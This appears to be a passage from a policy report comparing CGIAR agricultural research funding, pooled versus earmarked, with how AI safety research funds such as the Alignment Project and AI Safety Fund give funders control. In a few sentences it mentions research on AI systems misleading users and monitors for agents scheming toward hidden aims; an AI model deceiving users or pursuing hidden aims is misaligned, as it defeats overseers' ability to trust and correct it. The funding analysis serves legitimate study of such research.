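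The 46% also covers only the pooled fund. Most of the CGIAR's money goes directly to centers, and nearly all of that is tied to projects. Even if the CGIAR's total funding fell to $800 million in 2026 (an invented figure), the $104 million in unrestricted money would be 13% of the total.

### Aid cuts or a change of channel?

Governments were cutting aid generally. *Agrifood science in transition*, an IFPRI opinion piece from May 2025 by two of the food policy center's managers, reported that aid fell by 7.1% between 2023 and 2024 and would probably fall by another 7.9% in 2025.

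If donors had cut the pool at these rates, in line with aid generally, contributions would have fallen from $323 million in 2023 to $276 million after two years, and to about $254 million after a third year at the second year's rate. The baseline for 2026 is $202 million. On these assumptions, general aid cuts explain a little more than half of the fall.

That estimate is fragile, because the 2025 rate was a projection and the third year is a guess. Total aid would have to drop by a third between 2024 and 2026 to explain the whole decline. That is a large drop, but the pool depends on a few governments, and some may have cut much more than average. Exchange rates matter too, because over half of the expected contributions are in currencies other than the dollar. The planners also discount uncertain pledges, so their baseline should be somewhat lower than what donors eventually pay.

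If donors had moved the missing money to projects, we would expect tied funding outside the pool to grow. The budgets include forecasts for a 2% levy on that funding. Planners expected the levy to raise $9.8 million in 2025 and $9.7 million in 2026, which implies about $490 million in tied grants each year. These forecasts suggest that tied funding held steady while the pool shrank by a third, but they may be out of date. The 2025 figure was based on collections from 2023, and the actual total for 2024 was about $650 million, so planners may have carried an old number forward. The CGIAR doesn't seem to have published system-wide revenue by channel for 2025 yet, and until it does, the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

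The pooled share can also fall without any donor switching from pooled to project funding. If an old donor cuts its pooled contribution from $10 million to $6 million and a new donor gives $4 million to a project, total funding stays the same but the pooled share falls from 100% to 60%. Something like this is probably happening at CGIAR, which reports that its efforts to find money outside traditional aid budgets have been slow and that the new money "mostly supports non-Portfolio activities".

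### How the centers responded

ICARDA, the center for agriculture in dry areas, received $14 million in pooled money in 2024 and $10.2 million in 2025, a fall of 27%. According to its *Financial Statements*, it tried to make up the difference with projects. The project agreements it could draw on in 2025 were worth $40.6 million, 19% more than the year before, but it spent only $33.4 million of that because of practical difficulties in carrying out the work. It ended the year with a deficit of $952,000, after surpluses every year since 2021.

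A project agreement therefore replaces pooled money slowly, because the center must hire people and start work before it can claim the income. If it spends less than planned, it also collects less towards its indirect costs. One of the new agreements was a $10 million project from the United Arab Emirates on the red palm weevil, a pest of date palms. The weevil is a serious problem in ICARDA's region, so the research may well be useful, but it doesn't replace whatever the pool had been paying for.

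ICARDA's list of financial risks includes donors moving money from bilateral grants into the CGIAR's pool, which could reduce the center's funding. The One CGIAR reform was trying to bring about exactly this shift. The worry is reasonable from the center's point of view, because it can't be sure of getting its share back.

Other centers had similar years. Pooled money at IWMI, the water institute, fell by 37%. The Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT had revenue of $177 million in 2025 and carried out $188 million of work, and its *Finances* describes "significant and sustained financial strain" and a recovery plan. None of these accounts shows whether the donors that left the pool were the ones that funded the new projects.

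In February 2026 the United States awarded $40 million directly to CIMMYT for drought- and heat-tolerant maize and wheat, seed collections, digital tools and early warning of crop pests. The common program could have covered all of this work, and much of it is the sort of global public good that critics of earmarking say project donors neglect. The award is nearly twice what the breeding program receives from the pool for all crops in 2026, although the announcement doesn't specify how many years the award covers.

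The United States had put almost nothing into Window 1 for years, so the award doesn't show that it abandoned the pool. Some of the money may not be new either, since CIMMYT calls it a "renewed" commitment. Still, the award shows CIMMYT that a center with a strong reputation can raise large sums on its own while the common budget is shrinking. CIMMYT's director general, Bram Govaerts, sat on both the funding review and the working group that the CGIAR set up in 2025 to make pooling more attractive.

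### Seats on the Council

That working group first met in April 2025. Renaud Seligmann, then representing the World Bank, said the CGIAR had to deal with free riding and the risk that donors would leave Window 1. The group's brief also included examining whether pooled money could match project money "and vice versa". A match reserved for pooled gifts would be one of the stronger remedies in theory, but the final report doesn't propose one and concentrates on council seats, pledges and the levy.

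The existing rules already give free money more weight. A dollar through Window 1 counts three times towards a seat, a dollar through Window 2 twice, and a dollar through Window 3 or a bilateral grant once. A donor needs a weighted average of $10 million a year, as CGIAR's *Inception Report Working Group on Incentives for Portfolio Funding (W1/2)* (2025) explains. The effect depends on how much the donor gives:

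| Yearly contribution | All through Window 1 | All through Window 2 | All through Window 3 or bilateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4m | 12: seat | 8: no seat | 4: no seat |
| $6m | 18: seat | 12: seat | 6: no seat |
| $12m | 36: seat | 24: seat | 12: seat |

The weights give a small donor that wants a seat a strong reason to use Window 1, but they don't affect the donors that could do most for the pool. A donor with $12 million gets a seat whichever window it uses, and gains nothing more by exceeding the threshold. The American award to CIMMYT would earn a seat by itself if it ran for four years.

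In May 2025 the group was considering changes that would have closed this gap. One was to require a minimum share of Window 1 money from every donor with a seat, and another was to reconsider whether Window 3 and bilateral grants should count at all. Neither is among the November 2025 recommendations. Mendes (2025), in *Working Group on Incentives for Portfolio Funding (W1/2)*, proposes keeping the weights, raising the threshold in stages until 2030 and removing the limit on the number of seats. The CGIAR would repeat the calculation every year, using funding from the past two years, the current year and the next.

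A higher threshold would strengthen the incentive for some donors and leave others where they are. At $20 million, a donor giving $12 million would need to put some of its money through the pool, but a donor giving $25 million for projects would still be safe. (The $20 million is only an illustration, as the report doesn't propose a figure.)

### Pledges that count in any channel

Under the old rules, a new donor could get one of five temporary Council seats by pledging money for at least three years, but only pledges to the pooled fund counted. The working group proposes to merge this route with the ordinary one and count pledges through every channel, with the usual weights. A new donor that promised $10 million a year to a single center would then qualify for the Council.

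This weakens the incentive to pool, because the recommendation rewards a donor for the length and size of its commitment, and pooling becomes one of several ways to reach the total. It may still be good for research. Centers have often found long project grants more useful than unrestricted money that changes every year, because a three-year commitment lets them keep their staff, even if the donor has chosen the subject.

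The pool would benefit from longer commitments. At the Council's December 2025 meeting, Norway committed 264 million kroner for 2026–28, while Switzerland committed $15.5 million for 2025 with only three weeks of the year left, according to CGIAR's *Chair's Summary, SC23* (2025). The CGIAR keeps a reserve to fund programs during such delays, but it expected the balance to fall from $124 million at the start of 2024 to under $40 million at the end of 2025.

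### A new levy

In 2017, the CGIAR's finance directors fixed the levy at 2% for three years and planned to review it in 2020. The levy covered central costs until 2019, but by 2024 those costs had reached $55 million and the levy raised $16 million. The System Organization has since made large cuts, but Mendes warns that leaving the rate unchanged could still use up Window 1 money.

A uniform levy of nearly 5%, together with other central income, would cover all the central costs in the 2026 budget. The working group's early report suggested charging 1% on Window 1, 2% on Window 2 and 3–4% on everything else. Applied to the contributions expected in 2026, those rates would raise roughly $18–22 million, compared with $13.7 million now. Central costs require about $34 million, so unrestricted money would still have to cover part of them, though less than it does now.

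These rates would favor unrestricted funding, but the difference is probably too small to change many donors' minds. Many might not even notice it because, according to CGIAR, donors that use Window 3 tend to treat the levy as part of the center's overhead. If a donor pays $1 million for a project, including a fixed $120,000 for overhead, doubling the levy from 2% to 4% costs the donor nothing. The center is left with $80,000 for its own indirect costs instead of $100,000 and has to find the other $20,000 elsewhere. The levy would affect donors only if they paid it on top of everything else, and many bilateral grants don't cover the centers' existing overhead.

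The November report drops the suggested rates and calls for a review in 2026, but it does set a timetable. The new levy would apply to Windows 1 and 2 from 2027, to new Window 3 projects signed from January 2027, and to bilateral grants from the 2028 budget. The delay gives centers time to renegotiate their contracts. If the rate rises for everyone, however, pooled donors will pay the increase a year before bilateral donors, which would work against a reform meant to encourage pooling. If the Window 1 rate falls, its donors will benefit slightly from the early start. Whether the levy favors unrestricted funding therefore depends on a rate that the working group left open.

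CGIAR's summary of the June 2026 Council meeting lists no decision to set a new levy. It doesn't mention the seat proposals either, and the Council's 19 funders would have fitted within the old limit of 20.

### The centers take over the central board

The Council did adopt a different reform in June 2026. CGIAR (2026) announced that from 15 June the central board consists of six independent members and the chairs of 12 center boards. The centers therefore hold two thirds of the seats. In 2020, by contrast, members of the central board held two thirds of the votes on each center's board.

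The board now also appoints its own independent members. The Council had done this since the 2023 compromise, and Council members can serve on the committee that nominates them. CGIAR (2026) describes the new model as a fit for an "Integrated Partnership". In practice, the CGIAR has stopped trying to govern the centers from above and is asking them to govern the system jointly.

One advantage of this is that board chairs who agree on something together are much more likely to carry it out at their own centers. Central managers have spent years designing rules that each center's board then had to accept separately. The chairs also know what burden a rule will place on their center, which the seven overworked members of the old common boards often didn't.

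The chairs may protect their own centers, and they now hold a majority on the board, which reviews how the pooled money is divided before the budget goes to the Council. When centers divided pooled money in the research programs after 2011, several based the split on what each center had received before. The chairs also have a reason to resist a higher levy on project grants, because it would come partly out of their centers' overheads. The Council has told the chairs that it expects them to act "in the shared interests of the partnership", and the board is preparing a policy on conflicting objectives. A chair may still find it difficult to act that way when a decision would mean losing the center's plant breeders.

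Stronger central control wouldn't have solved the funding problem, because the board can't make a government pay into Window 1. The previous board, which the centers didn't control, couldn't either. The Council's next regular meeting is due in the last quarter of 2026, when it would normally approve the 2027 budget. The working group wanted the yearly count of donors' weighted contributions to start then, as part of the budget.

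## How much say do funders have in existing AI safety research funds?

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from doing harm, whether through misuse by people or bad behavior by the systems themselves. Many work on alignment, which the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines as developing systems that act according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behavior. Others work on control (stopping a system from doing damage even if it tries to), interpretability (studying what happens inside a system), or evaluations (testing what a system can do).

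If researchers in Toronto publish a reliable way to detect when an AI system is misleading its users, developers everywhere can use it. That makes the method a global public good, like the seeds in a CGIAR genebank, and funders are similarly tempted to free ride.

Some safety research is less public than this, because companies can keep their findings to themselves and some findings are dangerous to release. Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes a study of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. Independent experts in biosafety and national security will review the results and decide whether and when to publish them. A published method also protects few people until the companies building the most advanced systems adopt it.

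### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies, philanthropists and investors. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners had brought the total to £27 million (about $36 million) by the time it announced the first 60 grants. The project had received more than 800 applications from 42 countries.

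UK AISI publishes the research priorities for the Alignment Project, and outside experts advise on its direction. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* puts two questions first: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, and how to design systems that don't attempt such actions.

Applicants first submitted a short outline. UK AISI's own researchers judged each one on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team, and 101 made the shortlist. Each shortlisted team then spent several weeks improving its proposal with one of these researchers. A separate panel reviewed the full proposals, and a selection board made the decisions.

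Funders can still influence this process. Each one "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and some fund companies while others don't. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended four to six months for projects UK AISI funded directly, and six to 24 months for the coalition's projects in general. UK AISI's *How to apply* explains that funders may also set their own grant terms. So the Alignment Project is partly a pool and partly a shared application process through which funders can find projects they like. The published rules don't specify how much a funder's own score counts, or whether a funder can refuse to pay for a project the board has chosen.

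At least one funder has earmarked its contribution. Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, reports that the Canadian AI Safety Institute is giving up to $1 million for Canadian research. If these are Canadian dollars, that is roughly the cost of one average project. The fund supports 60 projects from a worldwide competition, so it might well have chosen a Canadian one anyway, in which case the earmark changes nothing. Amazon's cloud-computing business offered up to £5 million in credits for its own services. The credits don't dictate a research question, but they are of little use to researchers who need a salary, such as mathematicians.

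OpenAI's contribution is closer to unrestricted money. OpenAI announced $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total, in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. It said the money would fund more of the projects that had already passed review and wouldn't influence the selection. That would cover about twelve projects at the average grant of £450,000. But OpenAI joined after reviewers had assessed a large set of proposals, and a funder can give up control more easily when it knows roughly what its money would fund.

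UK AISI had planned to open another round in the summer of 2026, but by August applications were closed. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. The coalition has therefore never had to agree on a second round after seeing results from the first.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Frontier Model Forum, *Membership*). In October 2023 it launched the AI Safety Fund with over $10 million. Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) lists eight original funders: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, two family foundations, Eric Schmidt, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. None of the fund's announcements shows how much each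 funder gave.

The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran the AI Safety Fund at first and planned an advisory board to help set priorities. It invited the first grantees rather than holding an open competition. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, Meridian's managers limited support to research on deployed versions of the most advanced general-purpose models, which excluded theoretical work on AI systems that don't exist yet.

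Open calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and synthetic media followed in late 2024. AI Safety Fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), the call on agents, limited grants to $500,000 and one year. Applicants had to satisfy a conflict-of-interest policy, but criticizing the funders didn't disqualify them. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the 11 grantees, who were chosen from over 100 proposals and received more than $5 million in total.

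Meridian, the outside manager of the AI Safety Fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects on urgent problems.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has several people evaluating grants but usually only one funder, Jaan Tallinn. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports $34.3 million in recommended grants, mostly for reducing risks from AI. SFF expects to distribute $20–40 million in 2026.

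Its evaluators, called recommenders, estimate how much good each additional amount of money would do at each applicant. A recommender might think that the first $100,000 for a small research group would do more good than it would at any other applicant, but that the next $100,000 would do more elsewhere. Tallinn similarly sets how much he values letting each recommender direct more of his money. An algorithm combines these numbers into proposed grants, which the recommenders discuss and revise. In 2025 Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts.

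Tallinn therefore sets the priorities, decides how far to trust each adviser, and makes the final decision. This isn't earmarking in the CGIAR's sense, because he isn't taking his money back from a common pool. But the fund shows how a funder can use independent experts without handing them the decision.

The organizers also set aside money for particular values. In 2025 one group of recommenders concentrated on freedom and another on fairness, each with a planned $2–4 million. The freedom group recommended $14.0 million and the fairness group $1.8 million. Recommenders in all groups could support any eligible applicant, and applications that targeted freedom alone received only $1.1 million. So assigning values to groups did little to restrict the money, and Tallinn's confidence in particular recommenders probably mattered more.

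Applicants could also take part of their money as a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if they raise donations elsewhere. These pledges made up $9.7 million of the total, and applicants who accepted them got a better evaluation. As with the World Bank's matching at the CGIAR after 1995, the matching money depends on other donors' choices, and the terms don't favor donations to a common fund.

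The process can also serve several funders. In a round in the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) made recommendations to both Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Funders can share the cost of expert evaluation this way even if they disagree about what to support.

### Newer joint funds

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in 2026, uses the same process for a larger group of funders. Its initial money comes from Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the field's funders. The digest lists expected grants of about $20 million for 2026, though many of its figures are estimates. The first recommendations are due on 23 October.

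It also lists the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors to act quickly on urgent needs. That fund has raised about $30 million over three years and is one of the Alignment Project's backers. Longview Philanthropy moves far more money, an estimated $350 million in 2026, but mostly by advising individual donors on their own grants.

| | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Lightcone Commons |
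|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | 16 governments, companies, philanthropies and investors | 4 AI companies, 4 philanthropic funders | Tallinn | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| Total | £27m | Over $10m | $34.3m in 2025 | About $20m expected in 2026 |
| Each funder's share | Public for OpenAI and, as upper limits, Canada and Amazon | Not public | All from Tallinn | Not public |
| Who sets the agenda | UK AISI, with outside advisers | The fund's managers, with advisers; the companies' role is not public | Tallinn and the organizers | Not public |
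| Who selects grants | A selection board, after expert review | Evaluators; who makes the final decision is not public | Recommenders, then Tallinn | Recommenders; the funders' role is not public |
| Can a funder name a topic? | Canada named a country; rules for topics are not public | Not public | Yes | Not public |
| Can it choose among applicants? | It can score them; the effect is not public | Not public | Yes | Not public |
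| Can it withhold its share? | Not public | Not public | Yes | Not public |

The gaps in the table matter most for the AI Safety Fund. Its managers call it independent of its funders, but an outsider can't check this without knowing who approves the topics and the final list.

### Who gets the free money?

A fund can leave its funders in control and still give researchers freedom, or it can limit both. Tallinn keeps a lot of control, but nearly all of the 2025 recommendations are for "general support" of an organization or one of its teams. A director can use such a grant for salaries, an untested idea or a new computer. For the recipient, it resembles an unrestricted grant to a CGIAR center.

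The Alignment Project gives its researchers much less freedom. They have to agree on milestones and a budget, and they are normally paid monthly, after doing the work. Even if OpenAI put no conditions on its £5.6 million, the researchers who receive the money have tightly restricted grants, much as CGIAR centers do with Window 1 money.

UK AISI pays the full eligible cost of a project, including a share of rent and administration, which avoids one of the CGIAR's problems. But it won't pay for training, or for equipment that researchers would use mainly after the project ends. Project funding at the CGIAR similarly neglected laboratories. Short projects also make hiring difficult. Applicants pointed out at a webinar that they couldn't recruit researchers within two weeks of signing an agreement, and UK AISI said it could accept later starts.

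### Where the funders' agendas differ

Recent calls and stated priorities show considerable differences:

| Funder | What it favors |
|---|---|
| UK AISI, through the Alignment Project | Alignment and control, including theory from mathematics, economics and cognitive science |
| AI Safety Fund | Evaluations of advanced models, misuse in biology and cybersecurity, oversight of agents |
| OpenAI, when funding outsiders | Conceptual and theoretical work that doesn't depend on today's methods |
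| OpenAI Foundation | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, effects on young people |
| Jaan Tallinn | Limits on AI such as liability laws, speed limits and off-switches, and some beneficial uses |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | Preventing misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between them |

The last three rows come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

Theory and evaluation differ most. The Alignment Project is paying the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris to study how incentives and information could shape an AI system's behavior. They would have had difficulty getting money from the AI Safety Fund, which required research on agents to apply directly to advanced models. That fund paid SecureBio, a nonprofit, to test whether agents can carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm. Theory may take years to become useful, while a test of current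 models can reveal a danger to developers this year but may be out of date by the next.

Other work would suit several funders. Apollo Research is using money from the AI Safety Fund to build monitors that watch AI agents for signs of scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims. These monitors would also fit the Alignment Project's question about control.

Interpretability is harder to classify. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, received an Alignment Project grant partly to make a model's reasoning easier to inspect. Its approach is to have parts of the system communicate in ordinary language, which differs from examining the computations inside it. A funder that wanted research on those computations could reasonably say that the grant didn't serve its purpose, although both parties would call the subject "transparency".

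Funders may disagree most over whether to make AI safer or to limit its development. Tallinn's priorities include committees that could veto AI projects, which an AI company is unlikely to fund. He still contributed to the AI Safety Fund alongside four AI companies. A funder with strong views can support the work that all the funders agree on and pay for its other priorities itself, much as CGIAR donors combined pooled contributions with bilateral grants.

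The experts who advise a single funder can also disagree. These are some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations for 2025:

| Organization | Main group | Freedom group | Fairness group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 |
| SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 |

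The groups disagreed less than these figures suggest. At least in 2023, recommenders took turns distributing money, so a group might give little to an organization because another had already funded it. Still, a joint committee probably could not have given each group what it wanted from the same budget.

### AI companies as funders

Governments that fund CGIAR research rarely sell the crop varieties that scientists test, whereas AI companies may fund research on their own products. A company can benefit greatly from a better way to stop its system from misleading users, but it may not welcome a public demonstration that its latest model helps amateurs make a biological weapon. We might therefore expect companies to prefer research that fixes problems over research that exposes them.

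The AI Safety Fund's grants don't obviously fit this pattern. Besides SecureBio's tests, the fund supported a study of how much AI helps people attack industrial control systems, and work by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, on the gap between models' safeguards and their attackers. Several of these projects could embarrass a funder. But the list of grants is weak evidence of independence, because we don't know which proposals the fund rejected or which topics its managers never offered.

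The change of manager weakened one safeguard, because Meridian, an outside organization, no longer stands between the companies and the applicants. The Forum now runs the fund, and Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* explains that representatives of its member companies sit on the board that oversees the Forum. Amazon and Meta are therefore represented in the governance of the fund's manager, although they aren't among the fund's original backers. The philanthropic funders are original backers but have no seats as Forum members. The board doesn't necessarily pick grants. The fund may have separate rules that prevent it from doing so, and if so, publishing them would help.

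Companies can also influence research without taking part in grant decisions. Many experiments need large amounts of computing power or detailed access to a model, and the company decides who gets it. OpenAI acknowledges that outsiders often find such work difficult. A researcher who receives $500,000 to study a model can learn much less if the developer permits only ordinary customer access. A CGIAR donor could hurt a wheat program by withholding money, but couldn't block researchers' access to the wheat itself.

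But a company has less need to earmark its outside grants because it has its own laboratory. OpenAI says it focuses its internal research on work that needs its models and computing power, and wants outsiders to test different assumptions in case today's methods stop working. If it already spends what it wants on its own agenda, it may value another dollar for that agenda less than a dollar for theory elsewhere. In the two-donor example, this would raise the value of common work relative to the donor's own topic.

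The argument is plausible, and OpenAI's gift fits it. But following it lets a company choose which research stays private. The most useful findings about an advanced model may come from the internal work, where the company controls publication. The joint fund also receives a small part of what the company and its affiliates can spend. According to a rough estimate in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026. That is over thirty times OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project.

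### How similar is this to the CGIAR?

| | CGIAR | AI safety funds | Effect on earmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders | 19 on its Council, mostly governments and development banks | From 1 to 16, of very different kinds | More likely in mixed funds |
| Size | $1,050m in 2024, a third of it pooled | About $10–36m | Less likely inside a fund |
| Recipients | 13 permanent centers in the shared agreement | Many universities, companies and nonprofits | More likely outside a fund |
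| Measures of success | Fairly clear for breeding, unclear for policy | No agreed measure | Could go either way |
| Pace of research | About a decade for a wheat variety | Grants of a few months to two years | Less likely for long, narrow earmarks |

The Alignment Project has slightly fewer funders than the CGIAR, but they have less in common. A British ministry wants national security, Canada wants research in Canada, and an investor may want a share in a company. These differences make earmarking more likely, though a strong leader partly offsets this. UK AISI had an agenda and staff in place before OpenAI and Microsoft joined, so new funders could accept the plan without negotiating it. But the coalition depends on its leader, and when UK AISI dropped its plans for a similar program, the project had no second round to offer.

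Funding for AI safety as a whole is also more concentrated than the CGIAR's was in the 1980s. The digest estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025. That is over 70% of the total for the funders the digest lists, though some money may be counted twice, and a far larger share than the United States had at the CGIAR. A funder that dominant largely sets the common agenda by itself and has little to gain from joining a pool. Smaller funders may then leave the basic work to it and restrict their own money to whatever it neglects.

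The small size of the joint funds should reduce earmarking within them. A government can defend giving £1 million to a shared program more easily than £50 million. A funder that wants its own topic can also pay for it elsewhere and leave its contribution to the fund unrestricted, but that only moves the earmarking outside the fund. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about 9% of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025, so even if a joint fund had no earmarks, donors could still choose the topic of nearly every dollar in the field.

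AI safety has no equivalent of CIMMYT or IRRI, with its own campus, a treaty with its host country and a seat on the central board. No center can therefore insist on its historical share of the pool, as several centers did in the CGIAR's research programs. But AI safety organizations can still raise money directly. FAR.AI and SecureBio both won AI Safety Fund grants in 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $919,000 for one and $754,000 for the other. A funder that dislikes a joint fund's rules can therefore support many of the same researchers directly. In the CGIAR, this ability to bypass the pool was a major reason attempts at pooling failed.

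CGIAR donors could count the hectares planted with a new variety, but nobody has a comparable measure for a theory of alignment, whose value may depend on systems that developers haven't built yet. This gives funders more room to disagree, and those who feel sure of their approach will want to earmark their money. A funder that admits it is unsure has less reason to earmark, since it can't tell whether its favorite topic is better than an expert panel's choice. OpenAI uses this kind of uncertainty to explain its support for varied outside research. But an uncertain funder may still prefer to back experts it trusts, as Tallinn does, rather than let other funders choose them.

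Research questions change much faster in AI than in wheat breeding. A five-year grant restricted to one test of one model would soon be useless, unlike a long grant restricted to wheat breeding. This discourages long, narrow earmarks, but it may also discourage pooling, because joint decisions take time. The Alignment Project scheduled its decisions for more than three months after its call, and a round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months. Lightcone Commons plans four rounds a year to shorten the wait. A funder that sees an urgent problem may still prefer to make a grant directly.

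### Objections to the comparison

The CGIAR has rarely featured in proposals for AI governance, which more often suggest a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. But CERN would be an odd guide to earmarking, since its member states owe yearly contributions based largely on national income. Funders of AI safety research give voluntarily, as the CGIAR's do, and can leave when they like.

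A more serious objection to the comparison is that the CGIAR supports institutions, while most AI safety funds award grants competitively. When donors all choose their own projects, a CGIAR center may neglect its laboratories. A grant program has no laboratories, but the researchers it funds do, so the damage would show up in their organizations' accounts instead of the fund's. The comparison would be much closer if funders created permanent safety institutes with shared computing facilities.

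AI safety funders also have different motives from most CGIAR donors, who pay to help farmers abroad. A British minister or an AI company may be at risk from the same AI systems as everyone else, which would make shared research worth more to each of them and favor pooling. But they may also disagree more fiercely about the research, because a finding that supports strict regulation could cost a company a lot of money.

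The AI funds are also very young. At the CGIAR, restricted money took more than 25 years to overtake unrestricted money. The AI Safety Fund has made two rounds of grants since 2023, and the Alignment Project has made one, so a gradual drift towards earmarking has not had time to appear in either.
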